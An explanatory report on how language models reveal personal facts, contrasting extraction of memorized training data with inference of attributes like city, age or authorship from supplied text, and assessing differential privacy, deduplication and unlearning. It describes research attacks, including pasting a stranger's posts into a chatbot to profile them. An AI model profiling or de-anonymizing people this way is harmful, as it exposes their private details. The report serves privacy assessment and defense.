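# Memorization versus inference: why training-data privacy defenses do not stop language models from deducing personal facts

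## Two ways a language model can reveal a personal fact

A language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it scraped from the web, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. These models worry privacy researchers because they can reveal personal facts in two ways. A model can repeat a fact that it stored during training, such as somebody's phone number. It can also deduce a fact, such as the city somebody lives in, from text that a user gives it later, even if the text never mentions the city. Developers have methods to limit the repetition of stored facts, and they sometimes describe the resulting model as privately trained, but these methods do not stop the model from deducing facts.

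The best-known case of repetition involves GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, ranked them by several measures of unusual confidence, and examined 1,800 of the top-ranked ones. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 of these matched passages in the training data. One gave a named individual's correct postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. That person had posted the details online as contact information for a software project, and agreed to let the researchers use the example. Sixteen of the 604 passages contained contact details of private individuals.

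A language model can deduce a personal fact from text that doesn't state it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a synthetic online comment, modelled on real ones so as not to expose anybody. The writer complains about a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne. To make a hook turn, a driver pulls over to the outermost lane, waits there, and then turns across all the other lanes. Melbourne is the most notable of the few places that let motor vehicles do this, which keeps the middle of the road clear for trams. Cyclists make hook turns in other cities too, so Melbourne is likely but not certain. On 520 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4's first guess at attributes such as location, age and income was right about 85% of the time.

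### Where the revealing information sits

A model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that determine its predictions. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. During training, a program runs the model on passages from the training data to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training minimizes −log ∏ f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where f is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. Carlini and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to this task, taken literally, is to memorize which token follows each sequence of tokens in the training set.

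Real models are far from that ideal. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on text outside the training set, so most of what it learned was general, such as grammar, spelling and common facts. But its parameters encode some passages closely enough for it to reproduce their wording.

Run time is when somebody uses the finished model. Whatever the user types or pastes in becomes part of the input. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and appends it to the input, and the cycle repeats. The parameters normally stay as training left them.

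A language model memorizes particular training passages or facts when it stores them in a form it can reproduce. Extraction is getting a model to output memorized training data. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They also count how many training documents contain the string, because the definition would otherwise cover too much. For example, GPT-2 learned to complete "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. That zip code is public knowledge, whereas reproducing a private phone number that appears in only a handful of documents would reveal personal information.

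Attribute inference is deducing a personal attribute from supplied text that does not state it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions a crowded mall before the sunset prayer and a bill of 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced milky tea), and recalls coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. Industrial Area is a district of Doha, karak is typical of the Gulf, and the price fits Qatari currency, which together point to Qatar. A schoolchild of 2010 would now be about 28 to 33.

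In the GPT-2 case, the revealing information was in the parameters, as a stored copy of text about the person. The researchers extracted it with at most a few words of unrelated web text. In the Melbourne case, the comment contained the words "hook turn", and the parameters contained the general fact that Melbourne drivers make hook turns. Inferring the writer's city required both. The model learned that general fact in training too, so the two cases differ in whose data it learned from.

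### The counterfactual test

One way to tell memorization from deduction is to remove the person's data from the training set, retrain the model, and ask the same question again. If the model can still reveal the fact, it is deducing it; otherwise, it had memorized it. The retrained model can no longer give the contact details, because no other text implies that individual's phone number. It can still guess Melbourne, because the commenter's words are in the prompt and thousands of other documents still contain the city's traffic rules.

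Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization, use the same reasoning. If an attack recovers a fact from a model, and fails on a second model trained on the same data minus that record, the difference is evidence that the original model had memorized the fact. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a number:

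mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Here x is a training document, and accuracy is the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly. To estimate the score, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. A news report in all capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A boilerplate notice about new stock options scored under 0.04, because the models could learn its wording from near-identical notices.

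Personal data can get a misleadingly low score for the same reason the boilerplate does. Suppose a person's phone number appears on three web pages. Removing one page changes little, since the model can still learn the number from the other two. A test that removes only one page would therefore wrongly indicate that the model hasn't memorized the number. The test has to remove everything in the training set that contains the person's information. Retraining a large model for each person who asks would be too expensive, so the test serves as a standard for cheaper measurements to approximate.

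A model can infer many email addresses from a person's name and employer, without having memorized them. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 32 languages and found that nearly all successful completions of email addresses and phone numbers occurred when the prompt already contained most of the answer. Often the "leaked" phone number differed by a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found that the open model Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses exactly when given the text that came before each one. Some of those completions may be guesses that a model trained without the text would also make, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

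The opposite confusion also occurs, because a model can deduce a fact and still depend on training data about the person. Hartmann and colleagues imagine a training set in which one document names B as A's teacher and another places B on the faculty of university X. When asked where A studies, a capable model can deduce that the answer is X, though no document states it. But if the developer removes the document about A, the model can no longer deduce the answer. The test for judging training-data defenses is therefore whether the leak required the person's data to be in training, not whether the model reasoned.

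### Who can be exposed

Memorization can therefore expose only people whose information is in the training data. Staab and colleagues describe this threat as "bounded" to the data the model learned from. The group at risk is still very large. It includes people who never posted anything but whom others wrote about, and users whose chats a provider later trains on.

Attribute inference has no such limit. It can expose anyone whose text is given to the model, including someone who first posted online after training ended. Someone other than the author can supply the text. In the attack that Staab and colleagues describe, a stranger collects a person's forum posts, pastes them into a fixed prompt template for inferring the author's attributes, and sends the result to an ordinary commercial model. The stranger doesn't need to train a model or have access to its training data. Leaked or legally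 obtained chat logs would work equally well.

A language model can still infer some personal facts about people after their statements about themselves are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested this by removing every explicit self-disclosure from users' conversations with chatbots and having the open model Llama-3.3-70B guess attributes such as country and age. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, while always guessing the most common country scored 0.26. It scored 0.51 for age. How exposed a person is to this kind of inference therefore depends on the attribute and on what their text contains, not on whether the developer trained on that text.

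Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call a language model a "data-store" when it regurgitates training data and an "inference engine" when it deduces attributes.

### Words that mean two things

The word "inference" can confuse readers of this literature. In this report it means deducing a personal fact, but engineers also use it for running a trained model on any task. When Staab and colleagues write of text given "at inference time", they mean text supplied when the model is run, whether or not the model deduces anything from it.

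The term "attribute inference attack" is more confusing because it already had an established meaning before anyone tried the Melbourne kind of guess. In that older sense, the attacker has an incomplete record from the training set and uses the model to fill in the missing field. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) treats the term as a synonym for "model inversion" and cites attackers who worked out genetic markers from the output of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) had already given a formal definition, meant to isolate the risk to individuals in the training data. A clear name for this older attack is "training-record attribute inference."

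Even the older attack often works by deduction. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attackers who could query a model with attackers who had no model and guessed the missing fact from statistics about similar people. In one experiment, each attacker picked the 100 records most likely to belong to Hispanic people. With 5,000 comparison records, the attacker without the model was right 62% of the time and the one querying it 60%. Access to the model helped mainly when attackers knew little about the population. With 50 comparison records, the attacker without the model was right 24% of the time, the one querying it 33%, and one who could inspect the model's internals 50%. They conclude that most of the earlier attacks exploited population patterns, and that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training set.

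The double meaning has practical effects because some surveys put both senses in one category. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, place the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues in a chapter on attacks that expose training data. Most of the remedies listed next protect training data, and a hurried reader could easily assume they work against the Reddit attack too. Mireshghallah and Li, who carefully separate the two leaks, still list "Attribute Inference Attack" among research topics on training-data leakage and put the profiling of users in another category. As recently as November 2026, KC, Neekhra and colleagues, in *Beyond Disclosure*, grouped attribute inference with model inversion as a way to extract what a model has memorized, though they add that it is hard to separate from the model's ability to generalize.

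Memorization can also be confused with the "memory" feature of many chatbots, which saves notes from a user's earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones as supplied text. KC and colleagues rightly distinguish the two, because the user can usually view and delete the notes, and nobody can do that with a model's parameters. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes how the system first records facts the user stated and then draws conclusions the user never stated, which is attribute inference.

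### What an assessor has to ask

A hospital or school considering a model whose developer promises private training has to answer three questions. The first is which kind of leak is at issue, which depends on whether the model would still reveal the fact if the developer had never trained on the person's data. The second is which defense covers that leak. The usual candidates are differential privacy, deduplication and unlearning, and each offers a specific guarantee about training data that the hospital or school has to read closely. The third, which promises about training tend not to address, is who remains exposed when the defense works exactly as described.

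## How to tell a recalled fact from a deduced one

Researchers can run the counterfactual test on models they train for the purpose. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same English text and inserted extra material, including made-up biographies, into the training data of one model in each pair. If only that model can supply a made-up person's birthday, it learned the birthday from the inserted text. A hospital considering a commercial model can't run this test because it can't get a matching model trained without its patients' data.

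An outsider can still run four easier checks, though each can mislead. They can compare the date of the text with the model's training cutoff, ask the model to complete the text, try the same task on text by invented authors, and change the clue to see whether the answer changes. In their 2023 Reddit study, Staab and colleagues recognized that the models might be recalling facts rather than deducing them, and ran some of these checks.

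### The Reddit experiment

The 520 Reddit profiles contained 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. Staab and colleagues read the profiles and labelled whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They gave the comments to nine models, which made three ranked guesses per attribute. On the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%).

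GPT-4's guesses counted as right if they matched the researchers' labels, since nobody asked the Reddit users. Unlike the models, the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases. When a second labeller went over about a quarter of the data, the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors may have been due to doubtful labels.

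Part of the score also comes from facts that the text states outright. About a quarter of all the labels had the lowest hardness score, and in an invented sample for that level, the writer mentions having "a Masters degree in my pocket". *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* notes that privacy research sometimes counts such explicit statements as inference. A model that reports such a fact is neither recalling nor deducing it, because the fact is in the supplied text. Counting these cases as inference makes the model look better at deduction than it is.

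### Is the text newer than the model?

A model can't have memorized a text that didn't exist when its training ended. This doesn't rule out memorization of the Reddit comments, which had been online for years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. Staab and colleagues took them from a public archive that developers could also have used for training.

Passing the check is reassuring but not conclusive. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls a split by date "evidence, not proof", because developers report their own cutoffs, outsiders can't verify them, and later training blurs them. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) treat only text published after a model's release as completely safe from contamination.

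Testers can also compare scores on old and new text. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, found that models did not score systematically higher on Stack Exchange threads from 2008–2018 than on Hacker News threads from early 2026. This result gives no sign of memorization, though the two sets of threads differ in more than age.

The check also covers only the text being tested, so it can miss facts the model memorized from the author's other writing. If the Melbourne commuter had named their city in a 2015 comment, a new comment by the same person would pass the check even if the model had memorized the old one.

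### Can the model complete the passage?

The usual check for text older than the cutoff is to give the model the beginning of a passage and see whether it reproduces the rest. Staab and colleagues tested the 720 comments that were at least 100 tokens long, giving the model up to 100 tokens of a comment and having it produce the next 50. They read every continuation that scored above 0.6 for similarity, where 1 means identical. They found two well-known jokes, thirteen URLs, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme, all of which probably appear in many other places online. They concluded that the models had not memorized the comments.

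The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The 720 comments were only about an eighth of the total, and the team couldn't check the two Claude models because it had too little access to them. Chat models can also store text that they rarely reproduce in response to normal questions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that disrupted chat models' usual behavior and extracted up to 150 times more verbatim training text than typical queries did.

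Text that appears only once or twice in the training data, as most people's forum comments do, is especially hard to detect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tested statistical detectors of memorized exam questions and found them nearly perfect on heavily repeated questions but poor on lightly repeated ones.

### How researchers now measure extractable memorization

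Completion checks can also err the other way, by treating predictable text as memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, deal with this by comparing each passage with controls. These are passages of the same kind and length that the model can't have trained on, such as Wikipedia entries written after its cutoff. Each passage gets a score, typically the probability that the model produces its true ending from its beginning. For a passage s and N controls, they compute

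p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A tester who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm claims memorization only if p(s) is at most 0.01. With 999 controls, no more than nine may score at least as high as s.

Comparing a model's completions of training text with its completions of unseen text matters most for short strings. The open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the last ten tokens of 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on, but also of about 1.8% of comparable passages outside its training data. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore good guesses. Personal facts such as a city or an age are usually shorter than ten tokens, so a correct completion is weak evidence of memorization without this comparison.

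With longer passages, the method can detect memorization that no attacker would ever see. For 50-token endings from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen text such low probabilities that even 10⁻²⁷ could indicate memorization, but nobody could sample from the model long enough to obtain a passage that unlikely. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it beats the controls and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

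The method limits false alarms but not misses. Cooper and colleagues stress that when a passage fails the test, that is not evidence against memorization. Staab and colleagues needed to know that the models had stored nothing about the Reddit users, and even the 2026 method can't show that.

### Facts stored in other words

A model can fail to complete a passage and still have stored the facts in it. Wei and colleagues trained some models on several paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply the personal details. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies that appeared many times.

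*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (NeurIPS 2025) supports the same point. Models were trained on synthetic biographies, trained further to follow instructions, and then tested for leaks of personal details. Models that had memorized the biographies better word for word did not necessarily leak more in chat. Models that were better at working with knowledge leaked more easily, even when they were smaller. A completion score is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot will reveal when asked a question. A tester should also ask about the person directly, by name or username, without supplying any of their writing.

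### Does the model succeed on invented authors?

A model can't have trained on facts about a person who doesn't exist. If it correctly names an invented author's city after reading a newly written comment, it either deduced the city from the comment and general knowledge or guessed it by chance.

Staab and colleagues used language models to generate question-and-answer exchanges with invented users, then checked and relabelled them by hand. On the 525 examples they kept, GPT-4 was right 73.7% of the time, falling from 94.7% at the easiest level to 64.7% at the hardest. This is the study's best evidence that GPT-4 can deduce personal attributes, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied only on deduction for the real profiles. Its accuracy was about 12 points higher on those, which could be due to recall, easier comments or the different format.

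Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built a larger collection called SynthPAI. They used GPT-4 to write 300 profiles, then had language-model agents play these people in 103 discussion threads without explicitly stating their attributes. The agents wrote 7,823 comments. The researchers reviewed each comment and kept only the labels that matched the profile of the comment's author, so SynthPAI's labels are known to be correct, whereas the Reddit study's labels were opinions. Forty people who tried to tell SynthPAI comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

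GPT-4 scored highest of the 18 models, at 76%. The models scored about ten points lower than on the real Reddit profiles but ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the drop to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright. If recall had driven the original results, the drop would probably have been much larger.

SynthPAI has its own limits. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that its users have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. Language models also wrote the clues, which may make them easier for other language models to spot. The dataset and its labels have been public since 2024, so a model trained since then may have memorized the answers. A tester who wants to rule that out should write new profiles of invented people.

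### How accurate current models are

In the most recent SynthPAI test, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the direct prompting method of Staab and colleagues, and GPT-4o got 88.7% of 700 labels right. Part of the rise from 76% may come from easier marking, because *GraphProfiler* accepts a correct country when the label names a city. On real Reddit histories, the same method scored 92.1%, but only age and sex were tested. Scores have risen with general capability, so the best current models can probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

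Studies of newer models show that accuracy still depends heavily on the attribute being inferred. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) gave high scores to about 67% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about where users lived, but only 45% of those about family composition. Age remains difficult to infer from little text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models, five of them leading systems of mid-2026, match three answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. It reports misattributed ages and miscalibrated confidence.

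### Does the answer change with the clue?

The last check works on real people and needs no access to the training data. Suppose a tester replaces "hook turn" in the commuter's comment with "Michigan left", a maneuver typical of Michigan. If the model now answers Michigan, it is deducing the location from the clue. If it still answers Melbourne, either another clue points there or the model has stored something about the writer.

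Replacing a location clue in a comment is more informative than deleting it. A model that had memorized the comment might need the exact wording to recall who wrote it, so deleting the clue could prevent recall as well as deduction. If the new clue points to a different place and the model's answer changes to that place, the change is hard to explain by recall.

Khan and colleagues' system lists the posts behind each guess it makes about a user. They took attributes that it had guessed correctly, deleted the listed posts and ran it again. On SynthPAI, accuracy fell from 100% to 66.4%, compared with 80.9% after they deleted the same number of random posts. On real Reddit users, it fell to 73.3%, compared with 88.3% after random deletions. For one invented user, the system's guess at income changed from low to medium after they deleted posts about budgeting and part-time work, but not after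 random deletions.

The cited posts clearly mattered, but an answer that survives their deletion is not a sign of recall. About two thirds of the guesses about invented people survived, and GPT-4o is very unlikely to have stored anything about those people. Guesses can survive because people's posts repeat the same clues, and because some attributes, such as sex, are easy to guess right by luck. The attributes that GPT-4 still guessed after Staab and colleagues had anonymized the Reddit comments are not a sign of recall either.

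### Well-known people

The checks are least reliable for people who have written a lot online. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model can't have memorized them, and a completion check should find nothing.

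The model's success depended on what it had learned about the reviewers elsewhere. It was right on 76% of reviews by people whose names it rated as most familiar, and on none by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with over 500 recent posts in the same forum, but only 2% of comments by users with none.

One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described themself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", made a specialist point about economic growth and happiness, and used British spelling. The model deduced from these clues who the reviewer might be, but it needed stored knowledge of the few researchers who fit. By the counterfactual test, this leak depends on training data about the person, because a model that had never seen the reviewer's name couldn't have produced it. A model that recognizes a writer may also recall where they live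 or work, which would look like attribute inference from the text.

Desai and colleagues propose spotting such cases simply by asking the model beforehand how well it knows the name. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, and under 2% of texts by authors it said it didn't know at all. Visible reasoning is a much worse guide. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 knew only slightly, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%, apparently by helping it recall faint memories. A long explanation before an answer therefore doesn't show that the model deduced the answer.

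### Facts pieced together from training documents

Experiments have shown that language models can combine separate training documents to deduce a fact that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained models on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. A model could then state that the city was Paris. No document had identified it, so removing every sentence that named the secret would not have prevented the deduction.

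A completion check can't catch such a leak, because the training data never contained the revealing sentence. Changing clues in the prompt won't catch it either, because the prompt contains none. The sign is a correct answer, too specific to guess, to a question that comes with no text by or about the person.

Wei and colleagues found a weaker form of this with chat logs. They added conversations to the training data under random usernames, each written to fit a persona. The model did little better than chance when asked to match a username to one of ten personas. But when asked to match a persona to one of ten usernames, it was right up to 34% of the time for logs that appeared 64 times in training. Testing only the first task would have missed the leak.

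## What differential privacy, deduplication and unlearning protect

Developers have three main ways to keep a model from revealing its training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, deduplication removes repeated passages before training, and unlearning tries to remove chosen data afterwards. These methods don't change the text that a stranger pastes into the model at run time, and they aren't meant to remove general knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns.

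### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy applies to computations that involve chance. Training is one of these, because the same data can produce many slightly different models. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* gives the usual definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

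Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding one person's record to the training data can raise the probability of any outcome, such as the model reciting that person's phone number. The new probability is at most e^ε times the old one, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

To achieve this, the training software calculates how each example would change the parameters and shrinks ("clips") any change above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined change to hide the small effect each example still has.

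Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a developer trained on a particular record. Ignoring δ, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. When ε is 2, that is a factor of about 7.4, which raises the 1% to at most about 7%. When ε is 10, the 1% could rise above 99%, so "trained with differential privacy" means little unless the developer also gives ε. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* mentions one early system whose ε could run into the millions. In the paper's own experiments, which used much smaller models than today's, the values of ε that kept a model useful gave essentially meaningless guarantees, although known attacks still extracted fairly little.

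### VaultGemma

Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma is the best-documented differentially private language model. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, not a person or a document. The data-preparation software sometimes split a document across several sequences. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Protection weakens quickly as records add up. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, note that for c records together, the limit grows from e^ε to e^(εc). If a person's details appear in three sequences, the limit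 at ε = 2 is e⁶, or about 400, and a 1% suspicion could rise to about 80%. These are worst cases, and real leaks are usually much smaller.

VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy reproduced some text. Completion tests can miss stored facts, but this result is consistent with the mathematical guarantee that differential privacy provides.

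A hospital should also ask which stage of training the guarantee covers. Some developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data unprotected, and that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### The guarantee applied to the hook-turn comment

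If the Melbourne commuter's writing was never in the training data, they have no record to add or remove, so differential privacy's guarantee doesn't cover them.

Now suppose that the comment was in the training data, in a single sequence. Let S be the set of models that answer "Melbourne" when a stranger pastes the comment in, and suppose that training without the comment produces a model in S 99% of the time. With ε at 2, the formula limits the probability after adding the comment to 7.4 times 99%. This is more than 100%, so the formula sets no useful upper limit.

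Of the models trained without the comment, 1% fail to answer "Melbourne". The formula limits that share to 7.4% for models trained with the comment, again ignoring δ, so at least 92.6% still deduce the right answer.

Suppose a model that never saw a particular phone number would have a one in ten billion chance of producing it. If the number appears in only one training sequence, VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee keeps that chance below one in a billion.

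Differential privacy can also limit a deduction that depends on a very rare fact. If only one training sequence mentions that a particular village holds a festival, the guarantee limits how much the model can learn from that sequence, so a comment about the festival is harder to link to the village. But thousands of documents connect hook turns with Melbourne, and the guarantee is too weak to matter across that many records. Dwork and Naor intended this, because the method is meant to let people learn about large groups.

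### Why the definition leaves deduction out

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stricter goal that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet this goal in general. In their example, the radio host Terry Gross's exact height is sensitive, and somebody knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives average heights by nationality then reveals her height, even if she isn't in it.

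Their proof turns this into a general method. Someone who knows the data scrambles a secret about a person, using a key made from facts that users will learn from the database. The scrambled secret is useless by itself, but anyone with access to the database can unscramble it. Adding noise doesn't prevent this as long as users still learn something. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". A language model can reveal personal facts without such an adversary, because the commuter's comment serves the same purpose as the remark about Gross's height, and the model supplies the missing fact about Melbourne.

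Differential privacy guarantees that including a person's record in the training data will not make a harmful disclosure noticeably more likely, though such disclosures can still happen.

### The warfarin dispute

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested how far this promise helps patients. They studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin based on a patient's genes, age and other details. Their attacker knew a patient's stable dose and background, tried each possible gene variant in the model, and picked the one that best explained the dose. The attacker guessed correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model. Guesses were only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of the attacker's success came from the general link between genes and dose.

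Fredrikson and colleagues then trained the models with differential privacy. When ε was 1 or less, the attacker could no longer guess the gene variants accurately and did no better on patients in the training data than on others. But the added noise also made the models worse at choosing doses. In simulated trials with ε at 5 or less, the risk of death and other bad outcomes was up to 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing. Differential privacy removed the extra privacy risk to patients in the training data, as it is designed to, but it seems to have stopped the rest of the attack only by damaging the medical knowledge in the model.

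Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, answered attacks of this kind in a 2016 blog post (listed in Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022, *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography*). *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2018) counts him among those who judge the method by whether contributing data leaves people worse off. By that standard, most of the warfarin attack is not a privacy failure, because a patient who had refused to take part would have been almost as exposed.

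Ten experts, including Dwork and Naor, defended the same position in a dispute over the 2020 US census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues had predicted voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses, testing the method on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with census data released with differential privacy as with the older data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. The experts' reply, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), compares the predictions to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer, but the research that established the link did not violate his privacy. The experts write that to conclude otherwise is "to define science to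 be a privacy attack". They also point out that a voter who moves across the country can get a different prediction, just as GPT-4 should give a different city if the commuter's comment mentions a Michigan left.

### Why such deductions can still matter

The ten experts are right that differential privacy did what it promised in the census case, but a deduction can harm someone even when the method works perfectly. *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of Alice, whose insurer knows she smokes. A study that links smoking to lung cancer might lead the insurer to raise her premiums, whether or not she took part in it. Most people accept that harm because the research saves lives. A similar benefit is harder to name when a stranger works out which city an anonymous commuter lives in.

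Tschantz and colleagues describe a second view, that an observer should not be able to learn anything sensitive about the people who supplied the data. They illustrate the disagreement with a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, who may share a genetic condition. Differential privacy limits how much changing Ada's record can affect the result, but Byron's record still contains information about her, and other relatives' records might too. They conclude that both views are useful. Ada can rely on the guarantee of differential privacy when she decides whether to take part, but if the study itself would reveal too much about people like her, the participants may want to stop it.

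Limiting deductions directly is much harder. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) measures how far a result can shift an observer's belief about one person. If people's data are independent, ε also limits that shift. If the data are correlated, the shift can be much larger, and it depends on what the observer believed beforehand. For example, an observer who doesn't know how common cancer is among smokers can learn a lot about a particular smoker from the result. In some cases, a tiny increase in ε lets the observer deduce far more.

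Any limit on deduction therefore has to assume something about what observers already know. A census bureau might defend such an assumption, but the developer of a public chatbot would struggle to, since users can paste in any text about anyone. *Robust Privacy* (2026) treats the warfarin attack as a leak during use of the model and proposes a separate defense for that stage.

### Deduplication

Deduplication works because models mostly memorize text that they see many times. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Standard methods for detecting memorized text did little better than chance on passages that appeared only once. Xiong and colleagues report that in another study,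 models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data.

These are averages, and they come with no mathematical guarantee for any particular person. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication isn't enough to remove bank passwords or medical records, which may appear only once.

Deduplication also misses many repeats. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined a model whose developers had removed near-identical documents and another whose developers had removed repeated 50-token strings. Both memorized less than a model trained on the full data, but the study suggests that any method fast enough for such large datasets will miss some duplicates. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the second method can miss one that appears on several otherwise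 different pages.

Near-duplicates contribute more to memorization than developers once assumed. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested passages that share fragments but differ in some words, and found that each one strengthens the model's memory of the others. Such passages are common in widely used training sets. 10% of sequences had as many near-duplicates as exact copies.

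Even perfect deduplication would leave the link between hook turns and Melbourne in the training data. The link is general knowledge because many different documents contain it, and deduplication removes only repeated copies. A developer might delete 50 copies of a page of road rules, but one copy would remain, along with all the travel guides and forum posts that describe the maneuver in different words.

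### Unlearning

The most reliable way to make a model unlearn data is to retrain it from scratch without that data. The counterfactual test relies on the same kind of retraining, and the retrained model can still infer that the commuter is in Melbourne. Because retraining a large model is expensive, developers usually adjust the existing model instead, which at best closely approximates the retrained one.

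Researchers first proposed exact unlearning so that users could withdraw their data on request, but developers now also discuss it as a way to remove forbidden knowledge. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that a user can restore the removed knowledge by putting it in the prompt. They conclude that even exact unlearning can't control what a model does at run time, and that developers will also need to filter content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also cautions policymakers against expecting too much of the method.

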